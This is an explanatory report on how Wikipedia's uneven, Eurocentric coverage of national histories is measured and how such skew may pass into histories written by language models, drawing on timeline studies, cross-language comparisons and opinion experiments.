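# Regional Skew in Histories Written by Language Models: Measurement, Inheritance from Web Sources, and Correction

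## What does it mean for a history to be Eurocentric, and why ask it of language models?

A Eurocentric history treats Europe's past as the main line of world history and judges other regions' pasts by it. Historians have argued about Eurocentrism for decades, mostly as it appears in textbooks, university courses and their own research. The question now also applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them for accounts of the past that they once looked up in an encyclopedia. The models learned to write such accounts largely from text on the web. Wikipedia, one of the best-known sources of that text, gives European countries fuller and more even historical timelines than most other countries. Testing whether models reproduce, weaken or strengthen this imbalance requires a fairly exact definition of a Eurocentric answer.

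### What historians mean by the word

In an exchange with Dina Gusejnova, a historian of modern Europe, the medievalist Charles West defines Eurocentrism as the "conceptual privileging of Europe over the rest of the world" (West and Gusejnova 2021). He means treating Europe's history as more important in itself and as a universal benchmark of progress. Both historians object to using the word to mean just "about Europe". West's course on ninth-century Francia covers European history, but whether it is Eurocentric depends on how he teaches it. He also sees no problem with European schools giving European history more time than Indian or Kenyan schools do.

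*Centrisms and Centres in the Global Historian's Toolbox*, an essay on the methods of global history, makes the same distinction and adds that Eurocentrism need not be triumphant, since a fierce critique of the West can also assume that whatever mattered in world history came from Europe.

A simple count can reveal the crudest form of Eurocentrism. The essay's example is *The Story of Mankind*, an international bestseller by the Dutch-American historian Hendrik Willem van Loon. Of its 64 chapters, 49 cover only Europe and, later, North America. Nine cover prehistory and the ancient civilisations of Western Asia and Egypt, two cover Muhammad, Buddha and Confucius, and one covers colonialism. The book starts in Asia, then narrows its focus to Europe, and broadens it again only when Europeans sail to other parts of the world.

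National histories can follow the same pattern. A history of Ghana might open in 1471, when Portuguese sailors reached the Gold Coast, and go on to the fort at Elmina, the slave trade, British rule and independence in 1957. It would leave out the Akan state of Bono and the market town of Begho, which sent gold north towards the Sahara before the Portuguese arrived. Asante, the most powerful state in the region for much of two centuries, would appear as Britain's opponent in a series of wars.

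Chakrabarty (1992) argued in *Postcoloniality and the Artifice of History* that in academic history "Europe" remains the "sovereign, theoretical subject of all histories", including those called Indian, Chinese or Kenyan. He meant mainly an imagined Europe, the birthplace of modernity, rather than the actual continent. This problem is deeper than how many chapters each region gets. One symptom is what he called asymmetric ignorance, in which historians of India have to know the great works on European history, while historians of Europe can ignore Indian history without harming their reputations. Another is that scholars everywhere find European social theory useful for understanding their own societies, although the theorists who developed it knew little or nothing about those societies.

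Chakrabarty's main example is the plot of historical transition. Alexander Dow's *History of Hindostan*, published between 1770 and 1772, presented British conquest as a passage from despotism to the rule of law. Indian nationalists later rejected the conclusion that Indians were unfit for citizenship, but they kept the story of a transition from medieval to modern, in which India never quite becomes modern. Chakrabarty found the same pattern in his own work and in work he admired, such as Sumit Sarkar's textbook *Modern India*, which opens with a transition that remains "grievously incomplete".

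If Chakrabarty is right, neither the length of a history nor the nationality of its author settles whether it is Eurocentric, which makes Eurocentrism hard to test for. *Centrisms and Centres in the Global Historian's Toolbox* recounts how early postcolonial historians tried to do without terms such as class, labour and nationhood, and found that these concepts had already spread almost everywhere, even into the vocabulary of rural India and China. Some historians regard national history itself as a European import, which would make any timeline of "the history of Nigeria" suspect regardless of its contents. No test of a language model will resolve that dispute, but a test can measure narrower things.

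### Coverage, accuracy and framing

Regional skew is a systematic difference between world regions in how fully, how accurately, or from whose viewpoint an account tells their history. These differences can occur separately. Suppose, for example, that a user asks a model for a short history of Nigeria.

The answer begins in 1887, when a British consul deported Jaja of Opobo, a king and palm-oil trader who had tried to keep European merchants out of the inland markets. It goes on to the Aba women's revolt of 1929, the Enugu coal miners' strike of 1949, independence in 1960, the civil war of 1967 to 1970 and the return to civilian rule in 1999. The dates are all correct and Nigerians are the main actors throughout, but the answer omits everything before 1880, including Ife, the kingdom of Benin, Oyo and the Sokoto Caliphate. If the same model starts its history of France with the Gauls, and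 the same pattern holds for other countries in the two regions, that is coverage skew, a difference in how much an account says and about which periods. The term does not imply that anyone is to blame. Most African societies kept their history by oral tradition, so few written records predate European colonial rule, and a thin account of the early centuries may reflect the surviving documents as much as anyone's prejudice.

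Now suppose that the answer covers Nigeria well, with a paragraph each on Ife, Benin, Oyo and Sokoto, and takes a Nigerian viewpoint, but gets two dates wrong. It puts the jihad that created the Sokoto Caliphate in 1704 instead of 1804, and the British capture of Benin City in 1879 instead of 1897. A single answer like this shows only that the model makes mistakes. An accuracy gap is a difference between regions in the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly, so finding one requires asking many questions about both Nigeria and France and comparing the results.

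A third version covers every century, and a fact-checker would pass every sentence, but it introduces each period through Europeans. The ancient terracottas of Nok appear as objects found in a tin mine in 1928. The sculpture of Ife appears when the German ethnologist Leo Frobenius sees it in 1910, and Benin appears when the Portuguese reach it in the 1480s. Oyo appears as a supplier of captives to Atlantic traders, and Sokoto as the state that British troops defeated in 1903. This is framing skew, which means telling a region's past mainly through its contact with another region, or from that other region's viewpoint.

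A real answer of this last kind comes from a test of writing about cultural heritage, a field close to national history. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, asked a model why the Benin Bronzes, made in what is now southern Nigeria, are in an American museum. The answer stressed that the museum had purchased them and played down the British looting that put them on the market. The researchers class this as "historical bias", distinct from "detail inaccuracy", such as a wrong end date for China's Western Zhou period. Across 1,066 tasks and five small open models, they found some fault in more than 65% of the texts. That figure doesn't measure regional skew, because their eight categories of fault also include refusals and vague answers, and because they limited the models to 70 words, which would force any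 writer to leave things out.

Skewed coverage and skewed framing often occur together. In the South China Morning Post's *We must decolonise AI to overcome cultural bias in the classroom*, Queenie Luo and Michael Puett of Harvard describe asking ChatGPT for an outline of world history. The outline started with Mesopotamia, ancient China and the Indus Valley, then lost most of its non-European content, and was almost entirely European for the 16th to 19th centuries. Other regions then returned, mainly through their dealings with the West. Asking for different versions did not help. The outline is nearly the same as van Loon's table of contents, though the evidence is an opinion piece about a few exchanges with an older model.

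Framing skew also appears in answers to questions that aren't about history. *Insidious by Design* (2026) asked four models about economic development. None mentioned the theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, which the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney set out in 1972. ChatGPT noted that terms such as "underdeveloped" are problematic, then based its answer on them. Whether or not Rodney was right, a student would not learn from these answers that his argument exists.

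### How a source reaches an answer

A language model first learns by predicting words in a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus. What it learns about Benin or Burgundy at this stage comes from that text. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They show it good answers and reward the answers that people or other models prefer, which shapes its tone, the usual length of its answers and its caution on sensitive subjects. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. It contains the user's question and, usually, instructions from the developer that the user does not see. Some systems add retrieval, which fetches outside documents, often by a web search, and gives them to the model while it answers, without changing anything it learned in training.

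Each of these can carry a view of the past. The University of Luxembourg's *How AI sees the past* (2026) describes research on image generators by the historian Frédéric Clavert. He explains that the user's request and the training data contain different references to the past, and that filters added by the company also influence the result. For written history, Werner's *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge* (2026) reports a pilot study that put a fixed set of questions from a European history textbook to models in four set-ups. He found that an answer could look well grounded in sources and still contain one wrong fact that the whole account depended on. Retrieval therefore does not guarantee accuracy, and a finding about a model in one set-up may not hold in another.

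Wikipedia matters at two of these points, pretraining and retrieval. It is large, orderly and free to copy, and developers who have published what their pretraining data contains have commonly included it. For retrieval, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the companies that use its data services. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that Wikipedia accounts for a larger share of links in Google's AI summaries than on standard result pages.

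Estimates of Wikipedia's role in retrieval vary widely depending on who counts. In an analysis of 680 million citations by the firm Profound, cited by Search Engine Journal, Wikipedia made up 47.9% of citations to ChatGPT's ten most-cited sources, but only 5.7% of the equivalent total for Google's AI Overviews. Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?*, which draws on a commercial vendor's accounts, puts Wikipedia at 0.39% of 7.6 billion citations across five AI providers between May 2025 and August 2026, with a fall to 0.22% by July 2026. Much of the gap comes from the denominator, since Wikipedia's share of citations to the top ten sources is bound to exceed its share of all citations. Limy suggests that Wikipedia's influence is concentrated in particular types of query. Questions about history are plausibly one such type, but these totals cover queries of every kind.

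A model inherits skew when skew in its training or retrieved sources causes skew in its outputs. It amplifies the skew when its outputs are more skewed than its sources, and reduces it when they are less skewed. Suppose 60% of an encyclopedia's text on French history covers the years before 1880, compared with 30% of its text on Nigerian history, a gap of 30 percentage points. A model trained only on this encyclopedia has amplified the skew if its histories show a gap of 45 points, and reduced it if they show a gap of 10. An amplified skew may still be partly inherited, because inheritance describes the cause of the skew, while amplification and reduction describe how its size changes.

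An evaluator who finds a 30-point gap in the answers, without looking at the sources, cannot tell which of these has happened. The model's gap matches the encyclopedia's, but the model also learned from the rest of the web. If the gap there is 50 points, the model may have reduced the skew of its corpus as a whole. The skew in the answers may also come from something other than the sources. Post-training that favours short answers could lead the model to leave out the early centuries. So could the wording of the question, because "Nigeria" is a name from the 1890s and may steer a model towards the colonial period. For the same reason, the similarity between van Loon's chapters and ChatGPT's outline cannot show where the outline came from. Measuring the sources as well as the answers would show how their skews compare, but finding the cause requires changing the sources and seeing whether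 the answers change.

### What readers take from an accurate account

An experiment on learning history from AI text suggests that readers take more from it than the facts, which makes a model's selection and arrangement of true statements matter more. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) recruited a sample of 1,912 people that matched the United States population on several social and demographic measures. Each person read summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students campaigned for curricula on the histories and cultures of people of colour.

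The researchers randomly assigned which version a person read. One came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. The AI summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing. After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Cohen's d, in the last column, expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

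| Summary read | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. The default version matters most here because nobody had asked the model to lean either way, but its result is also the least secure. When Shu and colleagues split the readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default text had no significant effect in any group, whereas the liberal text moved all three by about 0.2 points and the conservative text moved only conservatives. Karell, the senior author, told AlphaGalileo that the effects are "modest but could compound" in someone who often asks chatbots for facts.

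The default summaries also show that GPT-4o did not simply copy Wikipedia's framing, at least on these subjects. Its accounts differed enough in slant from Wikipedia's on the same events to leave readers with different opinions. In further checks, the model leaned the same way on a wide range of similar events, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

The experiment used two American events, measured opinion on a left-right scale, and tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It therefore does not estimate how readers are affected by a history of Nigeria that starts in 1887, or one in which Benin appears only when the Portuguese arrive. It does show that emphasis can shift opinion even when every fact is correct, so checking a model's dates for each continent would miss part of what its readers absorb.

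## How unevenly does Wikipedia cover the histories of nations?

*Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017) compares the histories of 193 countries in dozens of languages by counting the years that articles mention. If a country's articles mention 1885 far more often than 1485, they probably devote more space to the 1880s than to the 1480s. The study is the main evidence that Wikipedia covers European pasts more fully and evenly than others. Its findings about which periods stand out in each region hold up fairly well, but its comparison of how many periods stand out is much weaker because the method favours countries with a lot of text.

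### Seventeen million dates

In July 2016 the researchers found the English article titled "History of X" for each member state of the United Nations, then followed Wikipedia's links to the same article in other languages. They used 30 editions, each in a language native to Europe and with more than 125,000 articles. They also collected every article linked from a national history, since a reader can reach it in one click. The number of articles per country ranged from 394 for the Federated States of Micronesia to 14,927 for Italy. The researchers extracted about 17 million four-digit numbers between 1000 and 2016 from a total of 773,121 articles.

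Some of those numbers are heights or populations rather than years. To estimate how many, the researchers sampled 3,300 numbers, ten for each century in each language. Three coders read the 40 characters on either side of each number, with a machine translation where necessary, and decided by majority whether it was a year. The coders agreed well (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The estimated error rate was below 4% for all but one of the languages, and the coders found no errors for the 20th century. The earliest part of every timeline is the least reliable, with an error rate of 24% for the 11th century, mainly because "1000" is so often a round number.

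Between 60% and 80% of the dates fall after 1800, depending on the edition, and very few fall before 1500. There are peaks at the Napoleonic wars, the two world wars and the 2000s. This recency bias appears in every edition and country. Samoilenko and colleagues compare it with a survey in which students from Europe, the United States and Japan named the most important events of the past thousand years. The students drew 60% of their events from the last 300 years, whereas a similar or larger share of Wikipedia's dates falls within little more than 200. The choice of subject explains part of the bias, since many of the 193 states are less than a century old.

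### The null model

Because every timeline leans towards the present, raw counts would make the 1940s look important everywhere. The researchers needed a baseline that allowed for this, and they built one by random drawing. Samoilenko (2021), in *Cultural Neighbourhoods*, the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, explains the procedure most plainly:

1. Put all the dates, from every country and edition, into one pool.
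2. Take a country with N dates, and draw N dates at random from the pool.
3. Count how many of the drawn dates fall in each decade.
4. Repeat the draw 1,000 times. For each decade, the average count is the expected number of mentions, and the spread of the counts gives a standard deviation.
5. Compare the country's real count with the expected one:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

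Suppose a country has 40,000 dates and 1% of the pool falls in the 1880s. The null model predicts 400 mentions of that decade, with a standard deviation of about 20. If the country's articles mention the 1880s 600 times, the z-score is about 10. The researchers call a decade a focal point if its z-score is above 6, and a z-score below −6 marks a decade with significantly fewer mentions than expected. They leave out any decade with fewer than 30 dates.

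The threshold is high because 193 countries and about 100 decades produce nearly 20,000 scores, and chance alone would push some of them past an ordinary threshold. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. Samoilenko gives that number as countries plus decades, or about 300, but it should be countries times decades, because each country is tested separately in each decade. The larger number requires a threshold of about 5, so 6 is strict enough if the null model's other assumptions hold.

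### Which periods stand out

The table shows where the focal points fall in the regions that Samoilenko and colleagues describe.

| Region | Periods with more mentions than the null model predicts |
|---|---|
| Western Europe | Much of the medieval and early modern periods, up to about 1800; also the 1780s and 1790s in France and the 1930s and 1940s in Germany |
| East Asia | Short peaks at the rise of Chinese dynasties (1120s, 1270s, 1360s, 1640s); the 13th century in Mongolia; the 1180s to 1190s, the 1330s and about 1600 in Japan |
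| North Africa | The medieval period, until about 1300 |
| Most of the rest of Africa | The European conquests of the late 19th century, and the years since decolonisation in the 1960s |
| Central America | The late 15th and early 16th centuries, and the wars of independence in the early 19th |
| North America | The American Revolution and the Civil War |
| Australia and New Zealand | The 1760s to 1780s, when James Cook's expeditions arrived |

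The researchers found no focal points in the Americas before Columbus or in Oceania before Europeans arrived. Their timelines start in the year 1000, which excludes the height of the Maya cities but includes the Aztec and Inca states.

They also grouped countries by the shape of their timelines. Most of Africa fell into a single group, defined by colonisation and decolonisation, while Europe split into several because its national timelines differ more from one another. The total of 18 groups depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose arbitrarily.

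Samoilenko and colleagues conclude that focal points outside Europe tend to mark periods that matter to Europe, which they call a Eurocentric bias. This description fits the Americas, Oceania and most of Africa, but it fits East Asia poorly. The peaks there are mostly domestic turning points, such as the founding of the Ming dynasty, although Chinese and Japanese timelines do become denser once European involvement grows in the 19th century. North Africa is ambiguous because the researchers connect its medieval peak to close contact with Europe, but the Fatimids, Almoravids and Almohads also ruled large states from North African capitals in those centuries. Only reading the articles would show whether they are about the Almohads' government or their wars in Spain.

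Year counts can therefore reveal coverage skew, but someone has to read the articles to detect framing skew. The researchers acknowledge that the labels on the peaks are historians' interpretations, and at least one is wrong. The paper attributes Japan's peak in the 1180s and 1190s to the rise of the Tokugawa shogunate, but the Kamakura shogunate arose in those decades, and the Tokugawa shogunate began four centuries later.

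### Why countries with more text have more focal points

The z-score depends on how many dates a country has, as well as on how unusual its timeline is. If p is a decade's share of the pool and q is its share of the country's dates, then

z ≈ √N × (q − p) / √(p(1 − p))

When a decade's share of a country's dates differs from the expected share by a fixed amount, z grows with the square root of N. The next table shows this for a decade with an expected share of 1% and an actual share of 1.5%.

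| Dates for the country | Expected mentions | Actual mentions | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 150 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 600 | 19.9 | 10.1 |

The three countries emphasise the decade equally, but only the one with 40,000 dates has a focal point. The effect on the real data could be large. The 773,121 articles average about 22 dates each. If that average held for every country, Italy would have roughly 328,000 dates and Micronesia 8,700. The same half-point excess would then give Italy a z-score of 29 and Micronesia 4.7.

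The problem is worst in the early centuries, where the claim about Europe's fuller timelines matters most. In a medieval decade with 0.1% of the pool, Italy would need about a third more mentions than expected to reach the threshold, while Micronesia would need three and a half times the expected number because of the rule that excludes decades with fewer than 30 dates.

A missing focal point in a thinly covered country is thus hard to interpret, because the decade may get no special emphasis or there may be too few dates to tell. A focal point that does appear there is more reliable, since it crossed the threshold despite the small number of dates, so the colonial peaks in African timelines are good evidence. The grouping of countries by shape is also fairly reliable, because the similarity measure compares the pattern of scores and ignores their overall size. However, some of the similarity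 within Africa may come from shared links. If twenty national histories link to one article on the Scramble for Africa, all twenty timelines receive its dates.

Focal points show how a country's coverage is distributed over time, not how much coverage it has. The expected counts for a country always add up to its real total, so an excess in some decades means a shortfall in others. Western Europe's focal points are medieval and early modern, so those centuries make up a larger share of its timelines than of the pool, and some later periods make up a smaller share. The reverse is true of most African timelines. The pool is only a point of comparison, not a fair division of attention, because it contains more dates from the largest editions and the most heavily covered countries.

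The null model also treats the 17 million mentions as independent draws, which weakens the results for every country. An article on the Battle of Waterloo may mention 1815 dozens of times, and articles on the battle in other languages mention it again. If mentions arrived in batches of ten from the same decade, the true standard deviation would be about 3.2 times as large, and the z-score of 10.1 in the table would drop to 3.2, well below the threshold. Many decades may therefore pass the test only because mentions are repeated.

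Both problems have simple remedies, which an evaluator of model-written histories could also use. One is to report the ratio of the actual share to the expected share, which is 1.5 in every row of the table regardless of the number of dates. The other is to redraw whole articles at random, rather than single dates, which would give a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty around that ratio.

### How much text each region gets

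The null model cannot detect differences in the volume of coverage, because it takes each country's total as given. If someone deleted nine in ten of Ghana's dates at random, the expected counts would shrink in proportion and the timeline would keep its shape. Volume has to be measured in other ways, such as by counting the articles behind each timeline. Italy has nearly 38 times as many articles as Micronesia, but also several hundred times as many people.

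The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* (2014) mapped articles with geographic coordinates in 44 language editions. Geography Education's 2015 piece of the same title reports that slightly more than half of the 3,336,473 articles fell inside a circle around part of Europe that contains about 2.5% of the world's land. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Africa had about 2.6% of the articles but 14% of the world's population. The map includes villages, rivers and railway stations as well as battlefields, so it measures general coverage rather than coverage of history. The institute notes that the English, Polish, German, Dutch and French editions have the most articles with coordinates, which helps explain Europe's dominance.

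More recently, an officer of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in SciDev.Net's *African science and tech missing from Wikipedia* that Africa accounts for around 10% of articles and 2% of editors. The 10% does not show an increase from the earlier 2.6%, because the earlier figure counted only articles with coordinates, and many articles about Africa have none.

### Languages, years and borders

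The most serious limitation Samoilenko and colleagues report is that all 30 languages are native to Europe. They excluded large editions such as Chinese, Arabic and Persian because their different calendars or numerals would have required separate methods for finding dates. A study confined to European languages would probably find some emphasis on Europe, and the researchers warn against extending their conclusions to Wikipedia as a whole. They were still surprised by the size of the imbalance, since people across Africa and Latin America read and write in English and Spanish. The list of articles also started from the English edition, so the study excluded any national history without an English counterpart.

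Counting years underrepresents events that can be dated only to a century, as is often the case where historians work from oral tradition and archaeology. An article that places the growth of Begho, a Ghanaian market town, in "the 15th century" adds nothing to Ghana's timeline, whereas one that gives the reign of a French king adds two dates to France's. The researchers accept that their method is less precise for such countries and for early periods in general. This suggests that the timelines understate how much Wikipedia contains about precolonial Africa, although nobody has measured the size of the error.

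Using modern states also causes problems. Several countries have changed their names or borders, and their earlier history may be in an article about a kingdom or an empire. Following links recovers some of this material, but it also brings in articles that are mainly about other places. The history of a former colony is likely to link to articles about the colonising power, and every date in those articles then counts towards the colony.

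### Do expert historians do better?

Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues (2018), in *(Don’t) Mention the War*, tested whether a professionally written encyclopedia is more balanced than Wikipedia, which volunteers write. They compared English Wikipedia with the Encyclopaedia Britannica, again for 193 countries. In February 2017 they collected the history section of each Britannica country article, the matching Wikipedia article and everything that either linked to, then extracted mentions of years from 1000 to 1999. They found 3,325,946 dates in Wikipedia and 326,021 in Britannica.

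Almost all of that tenfold difference comes from the linked articles. The national histories are about equally long, averaging 6,831 words in Wikipedia and 7,040 in Britannica. At Wikipedia's average of 1.68 dates per 100 words, its 193 national histories would contain roughly 22,000 dates, or less than 1% of the total. The timelines in both studies therefore mostly reflect the linked articles, and timelines built from the national histories alone might look different.

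The researchers compared the two encyclopedias using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two timelines divide their dates among the decades in identical proportions and 0 when they have no decade in common. Similarity averaged .88 across countries and ranged from .59 for San Marino to .98 for Botswana, Rwanda and Australia. Much of this agreement is shared recency bias, because two timelines that both concentrate on the 20th century will score highly however their other dates are distributed. When the researchers compared focal points instead, which removes the pattern common to all countries, the average similarity fell to .45.

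To measure how evenly a timeline covers the millennium, they used entropy:

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a country's dates in decade i. The researchers rescaled the result so that 0 means all the dates fall in a single decade and 1 means they are spread evenly over all 100 decades. A country with its dates spread evenly over only 50 decades would score 0.85, and one with its dates spread evenly over only 20 would score 0.65.

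European countries had the most even timelines in both encyclopedias, while the timelines of countries in Africa and Oceania concentrated on fewer decades. Entropy is better evidence of this difference than the number of focal points, because it does not grow with the square root of the number of dates. However, it is too low when a country has very few dates. A country with a perfectly even history but only 200 dates would lose about 0.06 points by chance. For the least covered country in Wikipedia, which has about 1,500 dates, the equivalent loss is less than 0.01, so small samples cannot explain the result for Wikipedia.

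Timelines in Britannica, which is written by experts, were generally more concentrated than Wikipedia's. Sparse data may explain some of the extra concentration, since only 98 countries had more than 1,000 dates in Britannica. Still, the only countries with more even timelines in Britannica were the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Spain and France, all large states in Western Europe.

Wikipedia and Britannica differ more in which events they favour. Wikipedia's German timeline stresses the Second World War and its French one the Revolution, while Britannica has no focal point for either country. Britannica's French timeline emphasises the 16th-century Wars of Religion and the expansion of the crown's lands from the 1180s. Britannica also gives proportionally more space to the centuries before 1900, so its recency bias is milder. For Africa, however, it noticeably emphasises colonisation and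 decolonisation, as Wikipedia does.

The details of the focal points may be unreliable because the study's threshold of 4 is too low for the number of comparisons. The z-scores also reached 50 in Britannica and 70 in Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's would be expected to be higher because it has ten times as many dates. Still, the entropy result alone shows that volunteers are not the whole cause of the imbalance. A curriculum or reference work written by experts may share it, so such sources are doubtful as a neutral standard for judging a model.

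### Has the picture changed since 2016?

The English Wikipedia grew from 4.6 million articles in 2015 to 6.9 million in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia*. Several large languages of Asia and Africa still have few articles for their number of speakers. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reports 160,000 articles in Hindi for 600 million speakers, 150,000 in Bengali for 230 million and 80,000 in Swahili for 100 million. The Hindi and Bengali editions are now large enough to meet the 2017 study's size threshold, but its restriction to European languages would still exclude them.

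Growth on this scale could have filled many gaps in national histories, but none of the more recent studies below repeats the count of dates by country. They mostly measure coverage of people and current events instead, and suggest the general imbalance has persisted.

*Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) summarises 2014 research on the top 100 biographies in each of 24 Wikipedia editions, which found that the leading historical figures were mostly Western men born after the 17th century. *Demographic disparity in Wikipedia coverage* (2025) followed more than a million biographies in the 12 largest editions between 2010 and 2020. It measured how many languages cover each person, how long the articles are and how similar their content is across languages. Women's presence in multiple languages had improved by 2015, but some underrepresented nationalities still had less coverage than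 others at the end of the decade. The study includes notable people of all kinds, many of them alive, so it is only indirect evidence of how Wikipedia covers history.

The same pattern appears in Wikidata, a database of structured facts that Wikipedia's editions share. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, concludes that the database includes many cultures but typically has more and better content on Western ones. One study in the review found a socio-economic gap in the citizenship of the people listed, wider than readers' interests would predict. Wikipedia's coverage also varies by type of event. *HistoryBankQA* (2025), which extracted historical events from Wikipedia in several languages, found that the English data lean heavily towards public figures and popular culture.

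Wikipedia's articles about current events will become part of the record that later histories draw on. In *Poor attention* (2023), Thorsten Ruprechter and colleagues studied about 17,500 event articles from four editions. Ruprechter told Fast Company Middle East that the poorer a country was, the less likely Wikipedia was to cover an event there, regardless of the event's magnitude (*Wikipedia is more likely to cover events in richer countries*). The research began with two attacks on 2 November 2020, one in Vienna and one in Kabul. The Vienna attack killed or injured far fewer people, yet when Ruprechter looked, the English article on the Kabul attack was very short and the German edition had none.

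The researchers do not attribute this to prejudice alone. According to *Wikipedia pays more attention to events in richer countries, say data scientists* (2023), they note that poor countries have fewer people with the means to volunteer, and that editors in Afghanistan may find an attack less newsworthy because attacks are more frequent there. Language also plays a part. *Between News and History* (2022) grouped the English edition's records of current events into topics and found that 46% of the topics with a geographic label concerned English-speaking countries, mainly the United States. Gaps in today's coverage will be difficult to fill in thirty years if nobody writes the articles while sources are plentiful.

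### Do the language editions agree?

A model may learn from many editions of Wikipedia at once, so it matters whether they give similar accounts. Samoilenko and colleagues compared their 30 editions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two editions that give year t the shares p(t) and q(t) of a country's dates, it is

J = ½ [Σ p(t) log₂(2p(t) / (p(t) + q(t))) + Σ q(t) log₂(2q(t) / (p(t) + q(t)))]

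The result is 0 if the two timelines are identical and 1 if they have no year in common. If one edition divides its mentions equally between 1885 and 1960 and another mentions only 1960, their divergence is about 0.31.

The real values were much lower. The median for each country lay between .06 and .16, although some pairs of editions differed by much more. Agreement was highest for European and African countries. Belgium's timeline was nearly the same in all 30 languages, and the Democratic Republic of Congo's was also among the most consistent. China, Japan, Australia, Malawi, Madagascar and the Netherlands had some of the least consistent timelines. China ranked low partly because the Russian edition gave less coverage than the others to the 1960s to 1980s, when the two communist powers were at odds.

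Wikipedia's language editions can agree about a country's history and still cover it unevenly. If every edition focuses on the years after 1880, their timelines will overlap closely, which may partly explain the high agreement on African histories. Editors and automated programs also copy material between editions, so thirty matching timelines may reflect far fewer independent judgements.

Two editions can also mention the same year and disagree about what happened in it. In 1809 French and Austrian armies fought at Aspern-Essling, outside Vienna, and until 2007 the French article recorded a French victory while the German one recorded an Austrian victory. *Converging “Truths”?* (2025), a working paper, follows more than 100 such battles through two decades of edits in 14 major editions. Work on battles is unusual in comparing editions. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*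 (2025), a guide to studying the encyclopedia's neutral-point-of-view policy, notes that most existing research covers only the English edition.

Articles in the winners' languages appeared about two years earlier than those in languages of uninvolved countries, and articles in the losers' languages about one year earlier. The winners' articles also started out longer. Over time the accounts moved closer together. After editors linked two editions' articles, disagreement over casualties fell sharply in the cases with figures from before the link. Disagreement over the size of the armies grew at first and began to shrink only after more than a year. *Converging “Truths”?* also compares the meaning of whole articles, using numerical representations from a language model, and finds that their distance from the multilingual average fell by 10% to 12% after links or standard summary boxes appeared.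 Some decline would be expected anyway, because the average comes from the 2020 versions, which the articles resembled more as 2020 approached.

The evidence for convergence is mixed even within this line of research. *Convergence of Truth Through Language Links in Historical Data* (Gradus, 2025), a master's thesis on 40 to 50 battles in six editions, found no general trend towards agreement. The figures rarely changed, and some discrepancies grew. The thesis extended the comparison to battles in Asia, Africa and South America, where a lack of editors and resources was a further obstacle. The larger project is still under way, and *Converging "Truths"?* (Kummer and Steffen, 2025) registers a follow-up experiment that runs until May 2027.

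*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) studies three events in Romanian history and shows how accounts of the same event can remain different across language editions. It examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, in which Wallachia, a principality in what is now Romania, defeated a Hungarian army in 1330. Only two of the sources appeared in more than one edition. A language model classified which side each citation supported, and human checkers largely agreed with its classifications.

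| Edition | Citations supporting the Romanian account | Citations supporting the Hungarian account |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| English | 31.8% | 0% |

Editors tend to cite books in languages they can read, so the lack of shared sources may be normal across Wikipedia, and the researchers did not test an uncontested event for comparison. The human checkers were also native speakers who might share the national views in question. Still, the editions differ greatly in which side their citations support. Counting years would not reveal this difference, since every edition can date the battle to 1330.

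Accounts also change over time. Creanga and colleagues scored 29 versions of articles on the two other events, from 2005 to 2024, on scales from 0 to 100. On the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940, the Romanian article's support for the Romanian position fell from 76 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian article's score rose to 72 in 2024, which the researchers tentatively connect with the war in Ukraine. On Vlad the Impaler's night attack against an Ottoman army in 1462, the Turkish edition emphasized Vlad's cruelty much more than the Romanian one did. The version of a history in a model's training data may therefore depend on which languages the data includes and when developers collected it.

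The researchers also gave a language model conflicting claims about the night attack from the Romanian and Turkish articles. When asked simply for a summary, the model often adopted one side's version, and the result scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When told to preserve the disagreement and attribute each claim, it scored 1.00. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because another instance of a language model did the scoring and rewarded much the same qualities that the researchers had requested in the second instruction. The low score is more informative because most users would type a plain request.

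## How can an imbalance in sources become an imbalance in a model?

An event that few web pages describe can drop out of a model's account of the past at several points. A crawler may never download those pages, or a filter may discard them. The event may appear too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it, or the model may learn it and still answer with something better known. Post-training may then change what the model mentions. Researchers have studied each of these steps, though mostly with general facts, news or food rather than history, and the evidence about what models learn is much stronger than the evidence about post-training.

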